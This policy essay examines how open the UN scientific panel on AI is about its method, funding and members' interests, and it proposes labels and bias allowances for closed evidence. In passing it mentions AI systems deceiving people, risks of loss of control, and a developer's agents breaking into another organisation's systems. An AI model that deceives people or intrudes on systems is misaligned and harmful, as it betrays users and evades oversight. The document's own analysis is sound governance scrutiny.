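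The resolution has two provisions on openness. Candidates must disclose every interest that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so. The resolution also encourages donations "that are made public in the interest of full transparency". It doesn't require the members' disclosures to be published, and it has no rules on search methods, outside review or dissent.

In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* of July 2026, the Panel acknowledges that the evidence on AI can be weak. It writes that companies largely design the methods for evaluating their own systems, that government experts mostly see the test data developers choose to share, and that the public therefore depends on developers' goodwill. It also lists questions it can't answer with confidence, including whether productivity gains on single tasks add up to economy-wide growth, how AI affects jobs, how much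 it raises the risk of deliberate pandemics, and whether governance instruments work in practice.

The Panel says much less about its own method. The report briefly describes the process, which took three months and included one three-day meeting in person and over 60 online. The table of contents lists no chapter on methods, and this description doesn't explain how members searched for sources or how many had to agree on a finding. The Panel describes the report as a basis for "wider consultation with external experts", so outside review seems to come afterwards.

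The co-chairs told diplomats more about how the Panel worked than they told readers of its report. According to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Yoshua Bengio told the General Assembly on 19 June that members had ranked seven working groups and joined the ones that suited their expertise. All members could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings, and a smaller group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, made urgent editorial decisions. This is a sensible way to write a report quickly, and the Panel could have described it in the report.

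The Panel publishes its references, which already lets outsiders find mistakes. At least seven works appear more than once, so the list has fewer sources than its 386 entries. Two neighbouring entries on language software for African health care have different authors and titles but the same web address, so at least one entry is wrong. The Panel describes AI systems deceiving people as "increasingly observed in practice" but cites only a 2024 survey. Newer studies may well support the claim, but readers can't tell whether the Panel considered them.

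The Panel's first chart shows the best FrontierMath score reaching 88% in 2026 on the benchmark's three easier tiers. Epoch AI's corrections in June covered 147 of the original 350 problems. Only 50 of the 350 were in the hardest tier, so at least 97 of the other 300 had faults. If all 97 had wrong answers in the key, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored about 68%. Either most of the faults were small or Epoch had already rescored the models, and a dated data file would show which.

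The UN's publicity overstated what the Panel had done. In a United Nations (2026) press release, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, called the realities in the report "independently verified". The Panel summarised published research and ran no tests, so it could verify a company's claim only if someone else had already done so.

### The critique from Umeå

A week later, Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University's AI Policy Lab objected in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) that readers have to take the Panel's independence on trust. The researchers say they have no evidence of capture and don't doubt the members' integrity.

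Critics point out that the Panel warns about developers testing themselves, yet takes much of its evidence on AI capabilities from developers and organisations close to them, without explaining how it corrects for this. The complaint is fair, although the sources have different ties to AI companies. The Panel's estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months comes from METR, which depends on AI companies for access. The FrontierMath scores come from Epoch AI, whose benchmark OpenAI paid for. The scores on another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, come from Scale AI, which sells training data to AI companies. Readers might want to discount these results by different amounts, but the Panel cites them all in the same way.

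The Panel acknowledges support from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and from the Omidyar Network Fund, part of the philanthropic group of eBay's founder, but doesn't publish the amounts, the conditions or the split between cash and help in kind. Tucker and colleagues find it awkward that a body worried about concentrated AI power depends on three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth. The Daily Caller News Foundation, an outlet on the American right, reports in *Guardian’s Funding Relationship With Liberal Group Omidyar Raises Conflict Of Interest Allegations* that Omidyar Network disclosed an investment in Anthropic in April 2024. The Panel cites several of Anthropic's own publications. Nothing suggests that the donation affected those choices, but without the amount, readers can't judge whether it could have.

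Tucker and colleagues also found no individual declarations of interests, and they accuse the Panel of smoothing over disagreement. Its members are supposed to document both consensus and dispute, but the report presents a "broad consensus" and notes that no member need endorse every point. Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, had defended this approach at the June briefing. She said that when 40 scientists must agree they "build toward the center", so readers would get "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She also said that any member could register an objection to a wording and that this dissent "stays visible". Tucker and colleagues found no such dissent in the published report, though it may be visible to other members.

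The criticism that the Panel smooths over disagreement is only partly fair, because it does report conflicting studies. It cites an American study that found a relative fall of about 15% in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, and Danish data that show almost no effect. But it treats the difference as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. Some of the gap may come from who was counted, since the American figure covers only young workers. The Panel also says elsewhere that research allows no clear conclusion about jobs. A member who preferred the simpler explanation would have had no way to record that view in the report. The Panel could publish anonymous counts, such as "31 of 40 members accept this explanation". These would also show whether the members who disagreed were more or less worried than the text implies.

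Tucker and colleagues make five proposals:

1. Publish the method, including how the Panel assesses evidence, sets priorities and decides when members disagree.
2. Publish records of deliberation, the evidence people submitted, and replies to expert comments.
3. Present competing views where no consensus exists, and use a fixed scale of words for confidence.
4. Publish every member's interests and the amounts and conditions of donations, and set up a standing committee with rules on when members must step aside.
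5. Pool the donations so that no government's money pays for a particular output, and separate the scientific work from the secretariat.

They think the Panel can carry out the first three itself but that the last two depend on governments and the UN Secretariat. That seems too cautious about declarations of interest, since nothing in the resolution stops members from publishing their own now.

The critics also disclose interests. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body whose 2024 report recommended creating the Panel, so she has reasons to want it to succeed and perhaps to be built as her group imagined. The lab also has EU grants. These ties don't weaken the points about missing amounts and declarations, which anyone can confirm in the report.

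### Pressure from governments and companies

The gaps go back to the negotiations. Tony Oweke writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that developing countries wanted governments to have some say in guiding the Panel and a larger part in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. They couldn't agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that doesn't specify how the Panel should get its rules of procedure. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, an assembly of member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest and on preparing reports.

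Governments agreed much more readily that the Panel should be independent of large technology companies. But Oweke counts four members out of 40 whose main job is at a large American technology company, and notes that some of these companies have faced accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their staff. Banning company employees would remove some of the few people who know first-hand how developers train leading models. The Panel would lose less by publishing members' interests and having them step aside from findings about their employers.

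Oweke writes that governments also didn't want the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat. That office now coordinates it. The Panel's FAQ describes the secretariat's role as support and states that the Panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". This partly answers Tucker and colleagues, who wondered whether governments must approve the Panel's reports line by line, as they do IPCC summaries. The staff who help with drafting work for the UN University but answer to the Panel on content.

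At the June briefing, the EU asked how the Panel manages conflicts of interest, given its members' ties to technology companies and national institutes. In closing remarks, Ressa listed four safeguards for independence: a balanced membership, members who serve as individuals, collective drafting, and continued engagement with every region. These are useful, but none covers what a member who owns shares in an AI company should do when the Panel discusses that company.

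The UN's main answer, in the FAQ, is that members must disclose their interests. The public sees only the short biographies on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page. It lists Bengio's posts, including co-president of LawZero, but not shares or grants. Such gaps make accusations hard to settle. When the Assembly appointed the members, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over Russia's nominee, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. A public declaration of interests would have given both sides information to argue from.

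The issue returned in September, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed companies it assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. A funding tie doesn't show that anyone changed a finding, and a company would be unlikely to ask for the report's warnings about loss of control and concentrated power. But the story would have done much less damage if the Panel had disclosed the ties itself in July.

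### How three other panels handle disclosure

On its *International AI Safety Report* page, the UK government has published the principles and procedures under which an international expert panel advises Bengio, whom it commissioned to chair the work. The transparency rules make an exception for confidential and classified material. Some exception is probably unavoidable, since governments won't share intelligence about cyberattacks with a panel that has to publish it. But readers can't tell which conclusions depend on undisclosed material, and the report could solve this by marking them.

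Any weakness in the AI Safety Report can pass to the UN Panel. Ressa told the Assembly that the Panel's members had relied on the report's synthesis, and they cite it for the statement about developers' goodwill. A reader who follows that citation finds a second summary with the same chair, and has to follow its references to reach a study.

The EU Panel's 60 experts help the European Commission enforce the AI Act. They can warn the Commission's AI Office that a general-purpose model may pose a risk across the Union. The Act requires each expert to be independent of AI providers and to make a public declaration of interests. Experts must also keep the information they obtain confidential, and the Act doesn't oblige them to publish their warnings.

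The IPCC requires its authors to respond to review comments in writing, and it publishes the comments and responses once a report is finished. The 2021 volume on physical science received about 78,000 comments. The IPCC also archives data and code behind many of that volume's charts. A standing committee reviews members' declarations of interests, which stay confidential.

| Panel | What outsiders can see | What stays private |
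|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | Findings, references, donors' names, a short account of the process | Members' declarations of interests, and the amounts and conditions of donations |
| AI Safety Report | Findings, references, principles and procedures | Confidential and classified matter |
| EU Panel | Members' declarations of interests | Information from companies, and any warnings the Commission doesn't publish |
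| IPCC | Findings, references, review comments and replies, data and code behind many charts | Members' declarations of interests |

Tucker and colleagues want the UN Panel to publish itemised declarations of interests, as the European Medicines Agency does in a searchable database. This would deter some candidates, especially those with business interests. But the Panel had 65 applicants for every seat, so it could lose a few and still have plenty to choose from.

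The UN Panel has to report annually, so it can't copy the IPCC's whole six- or seven-year assessment process, but it could copy parts of it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested releasing working-group reports as public preliminary drafts and finalizing them after consultation. If the Panel opened each draft to comment for a month and published the comments with its replies, it would have most of the review record the IPCC publishes, without the long wait. The Panel needs this more than the IPCC does because it has less time to find its own mistakes. Oweke notes that the Panel's thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, so the briefs would be a good place to start.

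### Should panels admit only open evidence?

Publishing a panel's own records wouldn't help readers check the studies it relies on, so some advocates of open science would have panels use only evidence with public data and code. This rule would keep companies' unsupported claims out of official reports, let anyone trace a finding to its source and rerun the analysis, and give developers who want governments to take their results seriously a reason to share more.

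But applied strictly to AI, the rule would exclude much of what governments know about the strongest models, including AISI's tests on the Zero Energy network, METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents, CAISI's private benchmarks and every company's account of its own incidents. It would also favour the wrong benchmarks. Of the three in the Panel's first chart, FrontierMath would fail because it keeps most of its questions private, while GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam would pass because their questions are public, even though that raises the risk of contamination.

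One precedent is the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2018 proposal to stop relying on studies of how pollution affects health unless the underlying data were open to independent checking. Supporters called this transparency, but opponents said it would exclude research based on confidential medical records, including the Six Cities study, which linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. The proposed rule would have treated that study like one no outsider had ever examined, even though an independent team had checked its private records in 2000 and largely confirmed the result.

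IPCC authors may use reports from outside scientific journals if they assess the source's quality, and unpublished material has to be available to reviewers who ask for it. The IPCC doesn't accept blogs, which makes sense for climate science because it has a large journal literature. But AI companies, METR and government institutes often publish first, or only, on their own websites. An AI panel would do better to judge a document by how far outsiders can check it than by where it appeared.

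### Labelling closed evidence

A panel could admit closed evidence, label it, and limit how much depends on it. Four labels would cover most cases:

| Label | What it means | Example | What the panel may do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Outsiders can get the data, the code and the model | Tests of Apertus, the Swiss model, with its published evaluation software | Support any finding, after checking for contamination |
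| Checked in private | An independent party examined the records and published its conclusions | METR's reading of OpenAI's transcripts | Support a main finding, with the terms of access stated |
| Described | The source explains its method, but no outsider has seen the records | Scale AI's scores on DualChem | Support a main finding only alongside independent evidence |
| Asserted | The source gives a result and no usable method | A score in a product announcement | Report it as the source's claim |

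When a panel combines numbers, it can apply the same idea arithmetically. Reviewers usually weight each estimate by its precision, 1/*s*², where *s* is the standard error. This favours companies, because they can afford more test runs and so report smaller errors. A panel can add an allowance, *b*, for bias that nobody outside can inspect:

weight = 1/(*s*² + *b*²)

Suppose an open study finds that a model completes 40% of a set of tasks, with a standard error of 4 points, and the developer reports 60%, with a standard error of 2. Ordinary weighting gives an average of 56%. With an allowance of 3 points for the open study and 15 for the developer, the average becomes 42%. If the developer's result is the only evidence, the panel can still use it, but the same allowance widens the 95% range from roughly 56–64% to 30–90%. The panel could then say little more than that the model can do some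 of the tasks.

A panel should base the allowance on evidence, such as the typical gap between companies' scores and those outsiders got when they later repeated the same tests. It could start with the disagreements that Reuel and colleagues found between organisations reporting the same measure. The formula also assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions. A developer may prefer high scores for coding and low scores for help with weapons, so the panel should consider which way each source is likely to lean. A company's admission that its own agents broke into another organisation's systems deserves more credit than a favourable score with the same label, though a frightening claim about a model's power can also serve as advertising.

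The labels measure how far others can check a result, but not the quality of the test. A public benchmark full of leaked questions would get the top label, and a careful private one would rank below it. The panel therefore needs to judge quality separately, as the IPCC does when it rates its confidence in a finding by the strength of the evidence and how far the sources agree. Members who work for a developer shouldn't grade its evidence, and the panel should publish a one-sentence explanation with each label so that the source can object.

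Graded rules are also open to abuse. The final version of the American pollution rule, issued in January 2021, dropped the outright exclusion and required the agency to give greater consideration to studies with accessible data. A federal court struck it down within weeks on procedural grounds. Health researchers had objected that even this version would sideline good studies whose data were withheld to protect patients' privacy. The "checked in private" label meets much of that objection, because a study can still support a main finding if an independent team has examined its records. For AI, the label would depend on companies giving those teams access.
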